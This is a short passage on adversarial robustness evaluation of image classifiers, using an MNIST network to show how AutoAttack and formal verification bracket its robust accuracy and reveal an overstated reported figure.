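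Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a lower bound requires a formal proof. Croce and Hein's re-test includes an MNIST network, trained to be verifiable, that has both bounds at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Its designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, and verification proves that the network classifies at least 93.32% of the test images correctly under every allowed perturbation. The reported figure was therefore at least 2.4 points too high.
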